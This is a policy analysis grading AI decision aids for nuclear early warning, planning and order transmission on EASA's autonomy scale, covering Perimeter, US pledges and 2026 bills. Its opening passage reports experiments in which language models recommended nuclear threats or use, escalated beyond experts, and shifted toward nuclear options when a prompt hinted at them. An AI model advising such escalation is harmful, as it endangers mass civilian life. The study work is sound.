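The eight models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their escalation answers, and most of these were threats. Gemini recommended actual nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers, but it also chose no escalation most often, at 58%. Seven of the eight models were most likely to choose a nuclear option when advising North Korea.

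A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation prompts. The team introduced some of this variation deliberately, by using a setting that lets answers vary and by shuffling the order of the options each time. A ministry could get steadier answers by turning the setting down, but they would be no more likely to be right.

In EASA's terms, the experiment tests a 1B function, because the model receives a description of what is happening and recommends what to do about it. Jensen and colleagues also summarise earlier studies with the same emphasis on choosing a response. In one, by Payne, models led opposing states through a crisis, and threats provoked escalation more often than they made the other side yield. In another, by Lamparth and colleagues, models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated US–China conflict.

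When the team added two sentences, one saying that the state's survival was at stake and the other that a nuclear strike was a possible response, three of the eight models chose nuclear options more often. The first sentence is, in effect, an assessment. Because the two were always added together, the result doesn't show which one affected the models, but it suggests that the wording of an assessment could influence a second aid that reads it.

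A test of assessment itself would give a model the raw reports from real launches and false alarms and score its probabilities against what happened. The well-known false alarms would make poor test cases, because a language model's training data probably includes their outcomes.

### Whether better assessment would lower the risk

Optimists mostly argue that AI could give leaders more time. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon, reasons that the sooner officials can accurately characterise a threat, the longer leaders have to develop options, consult advisers and think. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, writes that AI in early warning could help prevent escalation, but only if people understand its risks better. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, takes a similar position.

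Blank presents RYAN as a warning to the Pentagon about software built on false assumptions. He overstates how close the software brought the world to war, but he is right that its assumptions were false. American warning once ran through loosely linked regional commands, which could absorb a local mistake. Hayes fears that a centralised system could pass on the same mistake and amplify it within seconds.

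The Institute for Defense Analyses suggests watching for signs that an adversary is preparing to act, and starting to adapt plans at all levels of government before any missile is launched. This could give a president hours instead of minutes, but it would also create activity that the other side could see. The RYaN catalogue listed large exercises and changes in military communications as signs to look for, and the Board warned that American exercises or redeployments could set off the Soviet warning system. Aids on both sides could therefore report the other side's activity correctly and still mislead their users about its intentions.

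To address that problem, the Board wanted American analysts to give each plausible explanation two weights, one for roughly how likely it was and one for how much the country stood to lose by wrongly rejecting it. It criticised the analysts for settling too confidently in 1984 on the view that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of war. An aid could display the same explanations and weights. That display would probably be 1B on EASA's scale, a higher level than a fused picture that showed one explanation and hid the rest, because weighing the harm a mistake could do is part of choosing what to do.

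## Planning aids and the transmission of orders on the scale

Planning aids build the options a leader chooses from, so they are usually Level 1A or 1B under EASA's definitions. Software that also turns the chosen option into orders is Level 2A, even though a person makes the choice.

### What nuclear planning software does

US Strategic Command does its planning with a network of programs called ISPAN. Its main nuclear component, the Mission Planning and Analysis System (MPAS), "develops fully executable nuclear plans and options" for American leaders, according to Exchange Monitor's *STRATCOM Nuclear Planning Software Architecture to Be Upgraded*. An executable plan is very detailed. According to the think tank FDD (2019), the American war plan of the Cold War specified the targets, forces, delivery systems, routes and timing of the attack.

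Public documents describe the work only in outline. Planners first match weapons to targets. According to a US manual that the Nautilus Institute has published, they should consider the target's characteristics, the desired effect, the likely delivery error and any limits on the strike. They then generally choose the weapon with the best effect within those limits. They must also check that each weapon can reach its target and arrive on time, and estimate the effects of the whole strike. The U.S. Air Force listed "Enhanced Consequences Analysis" among the requirements for a later MPAS upgrade, for which it budgeted about $157 million over seven years.

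MPAS assembles the results into attack options at Levels I to IV. These levels are the Joint Staff's grades of planning detail and are unrelated to EASA's.

Plans also go out of date. According to another U.S. Air Force budget document, planning became more complicated because of cuts in the number of weapons, stricter accuracy requirements, delivery options and changing targets. With few weapons to spare, a small change can require others throughout a plan. If a submarine has to stay in port, planners must assign its targets to other weapons, whose own targets then need covering. Software can work through these reassignments much faster than people.

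None of these documents mentions machine learning, so the existing planning software may fall outside Issue 02 altogether.

### Planning in peacetime and in a crisis

In an Air Force news release, Welsh writes that ISPAN lets leaders and commanders plan for "deliberate and crisis nuclear scenarios". Deliberate planning happens in peacetime, when staff have months to check an option and senior officials can send it back. Crisis planning means changing an option or building a new one as events unfold.

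Replanning is more likely when a conventional war seems about to turn nuclear than after a missile warning, because a president with six hours could ask for a new option, while one with six minutes can only pick from existing ones. Such requests may become more common. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) quotes Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, as saying in August 2026 that the United States would focus on "rationally employable, limited options". A limited strike has to suit the war at hand, so planners can prepare less of it in advance.

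An aid's AI level is the same in peacetime and in a crisis because it reflects the most the software can do, but people can review far less of the aid's work in a crisis. Suppose an aid proposes 200 pairings of weapons and targets, and a planner needs five minutes to check each one. Checking them all takes almost 17 hours, which is two or three days' work in peacetime. In a crisis that allows two hours, the planner could check 24, or about one in eight.

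### Grading three planning aids

These aids are imaginary, like the warning and assessment aids. The end user is a planner at Strategic Command, and the high-level task is to prepare options for the president. The president doesn't use the software, so his authority doesn't affect the grade unless the concept of operations lists him as an end user too.

#### An effects calculator

The first planning aid estimates the damage, deaths and fallout from a strike that a planner has designed. It is Level 1A because it predicts consequences and offers no choice between courses of action.

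What the calculator counts can still bias the planner's choice, even though he has full authority to make it. If it included deaths from blast but not from fire and fallout, he would underestimate the destruction from every strike, especially strikes near cities.

#### A tool that ranks or omits options

The second aid generates many possible strikes and shows the planner the best few. EASA classifies this as Level 1B, even when the system shows only some of the alternatives.

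If a strike could include or exclude each of ten groups of targets, there would be 1,023 possible strikes before anyone considered weapons or timing. No president could read a list that long, and staff officers already shorten it by hand. A president can ask those officers why they dropped an option, and they may remember. If software shortened the list, it could keep a record of what it discarded, perhaps more reliable than the officers' memory, but only if the ministry had asked for one.

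A tool designed to find only attack options is unlikely to list waiting. The planner or the president can still choose to wait, but would have to think of it without the tool's help.

Ranking requires the tool to put different kinds of consequence on one scale. Suppose it scores each option by the percentage of military targets destroyed, minus *k* points for every 100,000 civilian deaths. Option A would destroy 90% of the targets and kill 300,000 civilians. Option B would destroy 60% and kill 50,000. Their scores are:

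A: 90 − 3*k*  
B: 60 − 0.5*k*

The tool is at level 1B for any value of *k*, but *k* determines which option ranks first. Option A does if *k* is below 12, and Option B does if it is above. With *k* at 10, A leads by 60 to 55, and with *k* at 15, B leads by 52.5 to 45. Whoever set *k* made a moral and political judgement, probably years before the crisis, and a president who saw only the ranking might not know that anyone had made it.

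#### A tool that turns the choice into orders

The third aid turns the president's chosen option into an order, encodes it and sends it to the launch crews. It may also send new targeting data to the weapons. The end user is now the command-center officer who enters the president's choice. After that entry, nobody has to act before the crews receive the order.

An aid that transmits an order to many launch crews is 2A, like the assistant that configures an aircraft for its approach once the pilot has decided. The order has more in common with a sequence of approach settings than with the single entry made by EASA's radio-frequency tool, which stays at 1B even when it sends an accepted frequency to the aircraft's electronics. A developer might cite that tool to argue for 1B, but EASA's rule for doubtful cases also points to 2A.

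### Why the grade moves at transmission

Nobody loses formal authority when an aid moves from level 1B to 2A, and the president makes the same decision in either case. The level rises because the software now acts on that decision as well as informing it.

Automatic transmission removes people who might have caught a mistake. If the president chose option 2 but option 12 went into the message, one of the officers who encode it today might notice. But officers also mistype and misread, and they take time that a president under attack may not have. Software that displayed the finished order and waited for someone to confirm it could be more reliable than either automatic transmission or encoding by officers, though confirming would take a few seconds.

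EASA also expects the end user of a 2A system to be able to intervene in everything it does. A pilot can abandon an automatic landing until very late in the approach, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch, so the officer would have to cancel the order before the crews acted on it. Bruce Blair estimated that Minuteman crews can fire about a minute after receiving a valid order. A cancellation would have to reach every crew and pass their checks within that minute.

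If the system had no means of cancelling, it wouldn't meet EASA's definition of directed oversight, and level 2A would be too low. The higher levels don't fit well either, because the officer is present but couldn't override the system even after an alert. EASA's table has no row for a machine that carries out a person's decision but can't be stopped by that person.

The 2A grade also covers much milder actions. An aid that loaded new targeting data into a missile after a planner had approved it would be 2A, even though crews could reload the old data at any time before launch.

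Encoding and sending a message doesn't require machine learning, and Issue 02 leaves conventional subsystems out of the grade. A learned ranking tool connected to an ordinary transmitter could therefore keep its 1B grade even if one keystroke sent the top-ranked option to the crews.

American forces have long had equipment that can do the last part of this step. The Emergency Rocket Communications System, now retired, would have used rockets to broadcast a launch order if other links had failed, and E-6B aircraft serve as a backup today. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* supposes that if the missile crews were dead, the backup equipment would have received the code and carried out the launch sequence by itself. Someone would still have had to decide to use the equipment, so its function would put it at level 2A.

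### Perimeter and the upper levels

Russian missile forces normally receive their orders through a Central Command Post in a bunker 30 metres deep near Moscow, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2019). The Soviet Union built Perimeter as a backup that would pass on launch orders after an attack had destroyed the leadership. Public accounts do not suggest that it used machine learning, so Issue 02 would not cover it, but its functions are still useful for testing the scale's upper levels.

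The accounts disagree about who, if anyone, would decide to launch. Blair (1993) wrote in the newspaper article *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that the system enabled thousands of warheads "to be launched automatically" if the top commanders were dead or out of action.

HF Underground's *Dead Hand System*, a wiki page, describes a sequence of checks. If the system detected signs of a nuclear explosion, it would test its links to the General Staff's war room. If a link still worked and no further signs of attack appeared for perhaps fifteen minutes to an hour, the system would shut down, on the assumption that officials were alive to give orders. If no link worked, it would transfer launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising an article by Nicholas Thompson in *Wired*, likewise says that one man with a launch button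 would make the decision.

In *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, Beudot describes three duty officers instead of one. Sensors would detect the light, pressure and ground shock of an attack. If ordered, Perimeter would fire command missiles that broadcast launch codes, and the surviving missiles would launch from their silos even if their crews were dead.

| Account | What the machinery does alone | What people do at the end | Level by function |
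|---|---|---|---|
| Blair | Launches the warheads after the leaders are gone | Nothing, if "automatically" covers the decision | 3B |
| HF Underground; Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation | Detects an attack, checks the links and hands over launch authority | A person in the bunker decides whether to launch | 2A for the launch; unclear for the handover |
| Beudot | Detects an attack, then relays launch codes once ordered | Three duty officers stand by, presumably to give or withhold the order | 2A |

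These accounts may conflict less than they seem. "Automatically" could mean that the missiles launch without their own crews once the codes arrive, even if an officer released the codes. Blair also reports that US intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles, fired 40 minutes apart, in a test of the system on 13 November 1984. If the first missile carried the order for the second, the test showed that the relay worked. The test would have looked the same to outside observers whether a person or a machine had ordered the first launch.

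The version with people in the bunker is more plausible because the more detailed accounts agree on it. But a wiki, a student essay and a summary of a magazine article are weak evidence of how a secret system worked in the 1980s, and even weaker evidence of how it works now.

The handover is hard to grade even if the wiki's description is accurate. The officer in the bunker doesn't need to consult the machine to refuse a launch, but he can't launch until the machine has determined that the General Staff is gone. In EASA's sense, he has full authority to refuse but none to launch on his own. Most people would want that arrangement, but EASA's table can't express it because it has only one authority entry per level.

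An assessor who treated the handover as a separate task would classify it as 3B if nobody could stop it, or as 3A if surviving leaders could step in after an alert. An assessor who followed EASA's ban on splitting up tasks would treat the handover as part of the retaliation task, in which a person makes the final decision, and would classify that task as 2A.

A fully automatic Perimeter would not qualify as 2A, because 2A requires someone who can monitor the system and intervene, and Perimeter would act precisely when that person was dead. In most accounts, a senior official would first have to switch Perimeter on during a crisis. One could argue that this official makes the decision in advance, on the condition that an attack follows, and that the machine only carries it out, but that would still not meet the requirement for monitoring and intervention.

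A system like this may also relieve time pressure on a leader who trusts it to retaliate, because waiting out an ambiguous warning no longer risks losing the ability to respond. A higher level of AI authority in the backup could therefore make a mistaken launch on warning less likely. However, a cut line and a single accidental explosion might satisfy the conditions on the wiki's list, and the officer in the bunker would then decide with far less information than a president has.

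### Pledges and laws on human control

Most official promises about AI and nuclear weapons are to keep people in control, but they differ in whether they cover the decision to use the weapons, its execution or the information behind it.

The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review committed the Biden administration to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. The same year, Britain, France and the United States made a similar commitment to human control and involvement. Britain also promised to maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons however it used AI. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

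Congress put a policy into law a month later. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* reproduces the provision, under which AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution" of the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. AI also should not compromise how weapons function or how crews validate messages from command authorities. In the same section, Congress welcomes AI in early warning networks and in planning, where it thinks AI could help reduce collateral damage.

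The defence act for fiscal 2026, signed in December 2025, seems to have added little on AI. *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight* (Liang, 2026) describes the act's nuclear provisions and mentions none about AI.

Several stricter bills followed in 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence act for fiscal 2027 would prohibit AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). S. 4113 would bar the Pentagon from using AI "to execute the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to Congress Docket's summary, *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would ban AI for executing a launch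 and "for the selection of targets for the use of a nuclear weapon".

None of the three was law by mid-October. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records that a vote to take up the committee's draft failed 50 to 46 on 14 July. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) lists the House version as passed by the full chamber and the Senate version as passed only by the committee.

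The table applies EASA's levels to these texts. Where it matters, it separates 2A systems that decide from 2A systems that carry out a person's decision.

| Text | Levels it excludes | Levels it allows | Where it is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| US posture review, 2022 | 3B; on a strict reading, anything critical that no person approves | 1A and 1B, if a person uses the output | How much the person must be able to check |
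| British and French statements, 2022 | 3B, probably 3A | 1A, 1B and 2A | Whether partial authority, as at 2B, counts as control |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | 3B and probably 3A, for the decision | 1A, 1B and 2A that carries out a decision | Warning, assessment, planning and transmission |
| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 | 3B by implication; 2A if no person acts after the president | 1A and 1B; 2A if launch crews still act | What AI may advise the president to do |
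| Senate committee draft, 2026 | 2A that decides, 2B, 3A and 3B | 1A, probably 1B, and 2A that carries out a decision | Choice of targets |
| S. 4113, 2026 | 2A and above, if the system carries out the launch | 1A and 1B | Choice of targets; advice on whether to launch |
| Gillibrand bill, 2026 | 1B and above for choosing targets; 2A and above for launch | 1A for warning and assessment | Whether estimating effects is part of choosing a target |

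#### What "in the loop" covers

The posture review's promise depends on what "in the loop" means. American writers on autonomous weapons generally use it to mean that a person must act before the machine can proceed. That meaning would rule out a transmission aid that sends the order without further human action. EASA uses the phrase more loosely, describing Level 3A as having an end user "in the loop of operations" even though that person may only be able to step in after an alert. Under EASA's usage, the promise rules out no level below 3B.

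The word "informing" makes the review broader than the later texts, because it covers warning and assessment as well as the order to launch. The review could exclude a Level 1A filter that deletes radar tracks before any officer sees them, since no human is involved in the deletion and it affects what the president learns. The review may therefore forbid a system at 1A, the lowest level in Issue 02, and permit one at 2A. A posture review expresses the policy of the administration that issues it, so it is unclear how much weight this one has had since Biden left office in January 2025.

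#### Deciding and executing

Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) links section 1638 to the position Biden shared with Xi, but the two cover different steps. The leaders' statement concerns who decides, so a system that transmitted the order and fired the missiles after a president's decision would satisfy it. Section 1638 calls for human action after the decision. It doesn't specify how many people must act or at which step, so an aid that replaced the command-center officers could comply as long as crews still turned the keys. The section also uses "should" rather than "shall" and sets out a policy without a penalty.

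The 2026 bills differ in the same way. The committee's draft would allow a 2A aid that carries out the president's choice, because it bans AI only from the decision, but S. 4113 could prohibit that aid because it bans AI from the execution. A lawmaker who wanted to cover both would have to write a bill that names both the decision and its execution.

"Use for a decision" is also ambiguous. If software recommends a launch and the president agrees, then on a strict reading he has used AI for the decision, which would put 1B under the committee's ban. The committee probably intended something narrower. In its draft, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI, and it leaves out the ban on nuclear targeting that Gillibrand had proposed eight days earlier.

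#### The ban on choosing targets

Gillibrand's bill is the only one of these texts that clearly covers Level 1. Using AI to rank targets, or to drop some from the list, would count as using it to select them, even if a planner approved the result. MPAS could still do this with conventional software, depending on how broadly a court read the bill's definition of AI.

Section 6 of the bill bans AI for choosing nuclear targets and executing a launch, but section 3 lists the same uses as "high-consequence" applications, which a senior official may approve for deployment after testing and legal review. Congress would have to settle which section prevails. Section 4 allows AI to support analysis and recommendations if the accountable person has the "authority and practical ability" to pause or override the system. EASA's definition of authority mentions only permission, so a grade of 1B or 2A does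 not guarantee the practical ability that section 4 requires.

#### International commitments

Perry World House concluded in November 2026 that governments find it easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons by itself but have not formally committed to renouncing one. Section 1638 is a partial exception, though it binds only the United States and only as a statement of policy. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls human launch authority a "broad political principle" that security agreements still have to turn into operational safeguards.

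The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without an agreed outcome document. In early December, the 75 countries that have committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). None of the 75 has nuclear weapons. Russia, which inherited Perimeter, has not joined any of the pledges in the table.

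## Whether two assessors would give the same grade

Two careful assessors could put the same decision aid at different levels and both quote EASA in support. EASA's own example of a system that taxis an aircraft to its gate shows how this can happen.

### The auto-taxi case

EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the finished Issue 02, includes Boeing's experimental auto-taxi system as a use case. In EASA's scenario, an aircraft is arriving at Seattle-Tacoma. The system listens for the flight's call sign, interprets the ground controller's taxi clearance and reads it back over the radio so the controller can catch a mistake. It then plans and displays a route. Once the crew has confirmed the route and activated the system, it controls the thrust, brakes and nosewheel while the crew monitors it and can take over.

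The system doesn't ask the pilots before it reads back the clearance. EASA accepts that this leaves them with only partial authority, which "would meet the description of a Level 2B system", but grades the system 2A. EASA argues that a system belongs at the level it "most closely aligns with", and that one or a few features of a higher level should not raise the grade.

EASA's best-fit classification of auto-taxi conflicts with its rules to take the highest level met and to assume the higher level when in doubt. Either rule would make auto-taxi 2B. EASA introduces the best-fit approach with the words "in general it is thought", and adds that the applicant and the regulator will discuss classifications case by case. The rules are more clearly authoritative, but the example may be a better guide to what EASA would accept.

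An assessor could even argue for 3A. Level 2 requires that the end user can intervene in every decision or action, and EASA says the pilots can override this system at any point except during the readback. The crew can correct the exchange with the controller, which probably keeps the system at Level 2, although correcting a message after someone has heard it gives them less control than stopping it.

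If applied to every case, EASA's reasoning about the readback would also exclude from 2A any system that makes its own decisions. In the auto-taxi case, EASA treats a step the machine takes without approval as a transfer of authority from the pilots. Yet a 2A system may continue an automatic landing without asking, and the pilot keeps full authority because he can go around.

Best fit would be risky in a warning center. Suppose an aid works under close supervision, except that it sends alerts about possible launches to other command posts without human approval. An assessor using best fit would probably keep it at 2A, since only one of its many features is unsupervised. But that feature could be the most dangerous thing the aid does, because in June 1980 a false message was enough to make bomber crews start their engines.

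### Who acts at Level 1

EASA's note allowing some automatic action at Level 1 contradicts its overview, as the radio-frequency tool showed. The note also contradicts the sentence just before it, where EASA writes that "support" implies that only the end user implements the selected action.

The overview and the classification table also differ on Level 2. In the overview, EASA describes a partial release of authority to the system across all of Level 2, but in the table a 2A user keeps full authority.

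For the warning aid that transmits a report once an officer has accepted it, one assessor could therefore cite the note and choose 1B, while another could cite the sentence before it and choose 2A. The rule for doubtful cases favours 2A, but it applies only if the first assessor considers the case doubtful.

Assessors could also disagree at the bottom of the scale. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes HaGen, a language-model tool that drafts hazard scenarios from aviation incident reports. Its developers put it at 1A because experts review, classify and accept every output before using it in certification work. But the end user has full authority at 1A, 1B and 2A, so expert review can't show that a tool is 1A. An analyst accepting or rejecting a draft is also doing much the same thing as a pilot deciding whether to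 use a suggested frequency, an example EASA puts at 1B.

The developers could defend 1A by replying that a hazard scenario is something to think about, not a course of action. A second assessor could reasonably accept or reject that defence. HaGen is a simple case because it is a desk tool whose users have time to read everything it produces.

### One filter under successive versions

EASA has also changed the scale. Its 2021 *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications* (Issue 01) had a single Level 2, which EASA saw no need to divide. Its table had no column for authority, and the guidance separated the upper levels by whether a person could closely oversee the system's decisions and override them.

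The line between levels 3A and 3B depended in Issue 01 on whether anyone could override the system, but in Issue 02 it depends on whether an end user is present. Andrew Mitchell's description of these levels matches Issue 01 rather than Issue 02, so he may have been using the older definition.

The 2023 draft of EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* uses two names for Level 2, "human-machine collaboration" in the foreword and "human-machine teaming" two pages later.

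Other changes could alter a grade. In Issue 01, EASA's examples of Level 2 included automatic communication with air traffic control after the pilot had validated a suggested frequency. Issue 02 replaces that example with a different one and keeps its own radio-frequency tool at Level 1B.

Issue 01 also excluded predefined tasks, such as following a set route, from decision-making. Issue 02 has no such sentence. This could affect the grade when a commander's instructions define "high confidence" as anything above 0.9. An assessor using Issue 01 could say that the commander is carrying out a predefined task when he compares the aid's figure with that threshold, and grade the aid 1A. Under Issue 02, the same assessor would have less reason to choose 1A over 1B.

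The table gives the grades under each version for two of the imagined warning aids: the filter that deletes tracks unlikely to be missiles, and the aid that sends a report once an officer accepts it.

| Version | Filter | Aid that sends an accepted report |
|---|---|---|
| Issue 01 (2021) | 1A, graded together with the officer's display | 2 |
| Issue 02 (2024) | 1A, graded together with the officer's display | 1B or 2A |
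| Descriptions of the scale from 2026 | 0, or 1A on a strict reading | 2, probably 2A |

The last row is provisional. EASA's September 2026 conference paper describes Level 2 as covering automatic "decisions or actions" under human oversight, which fits an aid that sends reports. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the line between Levels 0 and 1 in Proposed Issue 03 depends only on whether an end user is in direct contact with the AI. That would put the filter clearly at Level 0. But the conference paper adds the condition that the system have no link to decision-making, which leaves room for 1A.

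All three rows apply to a filter that uses machine learning. A filter made of hand-written rules has no level under Issue 01 or 02, and it might have none under Proposed Issue 03 either, even though that issue adds symbolic AI. According to the same essay, EASA distinguishes symbolic AI, in which a program draws its own inferences from stored knowledge, from traditional programs, in which people wrote out every rule.

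A ministry that graded the report-sending aid in 2021 and again in 2024 could therefore announce that the aid had moved from Level 2 to 1B, even though its software had not changed.

### Where the system ends

EASA tells applicants to use their own domain's definition of "system" and gives two examples. In airborne equipment, a system is a combination of related items that performs a specific function. In air traffic management, a "functional system" also includes procedures and people. A warning center is more like an air traffic control center than an aircraft, but a defence ministry could use either definition, or its own.

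Under the airborne definition, the warning officer is a user outside the system. The air traffic definition, taken literally, makes the officer and his written instructions part of the system, and the end user might be the commander who receives the report. EASA still counts air traffic controllers as end users, so it evidently doesn't intend that reading. But the air traffic definition does cover written instructions, which the airborne one leaves out, and instructions of this kind led Strategic Air Command's duty officer to alert the bombers in June 1980.

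The choice of equipment matters too. Suppose the learned filter feeds an officer's display, and another program sends alerts straight to the command posts.

| What the assessor includes | Level under Issue 02 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The filter and the display | 1A | Together they inform the officer |
| The filter, the display and a conventional sending program | 1A | Programs without machine learning don't count |
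| The filter, the display and a trained model that writes and sends the alerts | 2A or higher | The trained model acts automatically |

People at the command posts would receive the same alerts in the last two cases. EASA illustrates its highest-level rule with a table of functions. A blue box surrounds the functions that count, and the system takes the highest level among them. The rule is precise once someone has decided which functions belong in the box.

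### Which task the assessor names

Several descriptions of the high-level task can be accurate for the same screen. For example, software might display a probability of attack and turn the figure red at the level where instructions require officers to consider calling a conference.

The aid is 1A if the task is to monitor for missile launches, because the red figure is then information. It is 1B if the task is to decide whether to call a conference, because the figure then supports a choice between two actions. If the task is described more broadly, as protecting the country from surprise attack, the figure is one piece of information among hundreds, and 1A again looks reasonable.

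A contractor who wanted to satisfy fewer objectives would have a reason to describe the task as "monitor". A ministry could limit this freedom by requiring the task description to name what the user must do first after seeing the output. Here the user must decide whether to call a conference, which makes the aid 1B.

### Whose authority counts

EASA's table has a single column for the end user's authority, even though a system may have several users. In its examples, EASA chooses a main user. For Proxima, the virtual co-pilot, this is the pilot, and air traffic controllers are a "second layer". Controllers keep the same role as today, except that they know they are also dealing with an AI system. EASA's reasons for grading Proxima 2B mention only the pilot. In the auto-taxi case, EASA treats the system's interaction with air traffic control staff as secondary "for the time being", even though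 the disputed readback is addressed to a controller.

Choosing a main user works fairly well in aviation because the pilot is in command of the aircraft, but it can hide how much authority a system has when the pilot cannot act. EASA says Proxima can detect an incapacitated pilot and intervene in the flight path where appropriate. If the only pilot is unconscious, nobody aboard can override Proxima, and an assessor who graded it at its full capability might well argue for Level 3.

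Nuclear warning has no obvious main user. For example, an aid could draft NORAD's statement of confidence and show it to the warning officer. It would send the statement to NORAD's commander and the president at the same time unless the officer changed or stopped it within thirty seconds.

| User | What the aid does from this user's position | Level for this user alone |
|---|---|---|
| Warning officer | Sends a statement that the officer can change or stop | 2A |
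| Commander | Issues an assessment in his name that he can't stop | At least 3A |
| President | Supplies information about a possible attack | 1A |

A ministry could defend 2A because the officer supervises every statement. It could also defend 1A because the president only receives information, and the president's control over nuclear weapons is what politicians promise to preserve. An assessor who took the highest level would give at least 3A, which seems harsh for an aid that a trained officer watches. But a 2A grade would not show that the commander has lost his chance to disagree before the president hears the assessment.

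EASA defines authority as divided between a person and a machine, so its definition doesn't cover an officer whose use of a machine commits his superior to a course of action. Grading each user separately would show this problem, but the scale would lose the single number that makes it convenient.

### Older and newer scales

Graded scales of automation go back to 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised a ten-level one for operating undersea equipment remotely (*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, 2026). In its best-known form, the computer offers no help at level 1, offers a full set of options at 2, narrows them to a few at 3 and suggests one at 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. From level 7 it acts first. It always tells the person afterwards at 7, does so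 only if asked at 8, and only if it decides to at 9. At level 10 it acts and ignores the person.

| Version of the warning aid | Sheridan and Verplank | EASA, Issue 02 |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes unlikely tracks without telling anyone | No clear level; 8 to 10 if a deletion counts as a decision | 1A |
| Recommends reporting a warning as valid or false | 4 | 1B |
| Sends the report if the officer accepts it | 5 | 1B or 2A |
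| Sends the report unless the officer stops it within thirty seconds | 6 | At least 2A |

The older scale is better at distinguishing approval from a veto. With a veto, an officer who is on the telephone for thirty seconds has approved nothing, but the report still goes out. Both versions could be 2A under EASA's scale. The older scale is worse at grading the filter, because its levels describe choosing and acting but cover little of the analysis before a choice. The four functions that Sheridan and his colleagues set out in 2000, and that EASA adopted, make the filter easier to grade.

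Converting a grade from one scale to another doesn't remove the ambiguity. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026), for example, maps each of its own autonomy levels to an approximate range on the ten-level scale.

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 sorts weapon systems into a few broad categories. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and an operator-supervised autonomous weapon does the same but can be stopped by a person. Assessors would probably agree about all four versions of the warning aid, because none engages a target and so none fits a category. Broad categories can make agreement easy in this way, by leaving out the hard cases. A nuclear targeting aid comes closer to fitting a category,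 but the directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon's software to identify and prioritise targets if an operator keeps control of the selection.

A newer approach is to grade what a system has been seen to do, not what its design might permit. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI for running computer services, defines five levels of authority by the strongest behaviour a system performed during evaluation without a new human decision. Under that scheme, software that chooses its own diagnostic searches becomes more capable but gains no authority to change anything.

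If a grade covered only the modes that had been tested, assessors could check it against test logs, which should reduce disagreement. The drawback for nuclear aids is that an untested mode would not count. For example, EASA's rule would grade the warning software that the Pentagon has requested by its fully automated workflow. A grade based on testing could be much lower if testers had only used the software with an analyst present.

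### The dispute over using levels at all

In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended that the department stop using levels of autonomy. It thought the levels drew attention to the computer and away from its work with people, and that a single level hid how responsibilities change between mission phases and between ranks. The board wanted designers to state which functions and decisions belong to the person and which to the computer, in each phase and at each rank.

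For the aid with three users, the board's approach would produce something like the table above, which gives a reader more information than "2A" does. A designer would have to write down that the commander can't stop the statement, and someone might then object.

Levels have practical advantages, though. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework* cites the levels of driving automation published by the engineering body SAE as evidence that a scale can be the basis for regulation and industry practice where safety is critical. The framework also attaches stricter controls to higher levels of autonomy, and EASA uses its levels to choose which objectives apply. An applicant can't tell from a long description of functions when a new duty begins. Lawmakers face the same difficulty, because a forty-page division of responsibilities won't fit in a statute the way a limit such as "nothing above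 1B" would.

A ministry could publish both the level and the division of tasks from its concept of operations. The level would still be useful for setting a limit, and readers could check how the assessor had reached that level. But a limit is only as reliable as assessors' agreement about which systems exceed it, and hardly anyone has measured that agreement.

### What measured agreement there is

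No published study appears to have had independent assessors assign EASA levels to the same systems and compared the results. Agreement between applicants and EASA would not show that independent assessors would agree, because applicants and EASA discuss the level before deciding on it. In a nuclear program, the defence ministry might be both applicant and regulator, so there would be no second assessor.

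The nearest experiment tested frameworks for classifying AI systems in general. *Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021) reports the work, done at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University that worked with the OECD and the US Department of Homeland Security. Each framework listed characteristics of an AI system, such as its autonomy, with a few levels for each. Over two survey rounds, more than 360 people made over 1,800 classifications with four frameworks, and CSET compared how consistent and accurate the classifications were. Assessors can be consistent without being accurate, because they can all make the same mistake. The experiment did not include EASA's scale, but the same design would work for it.

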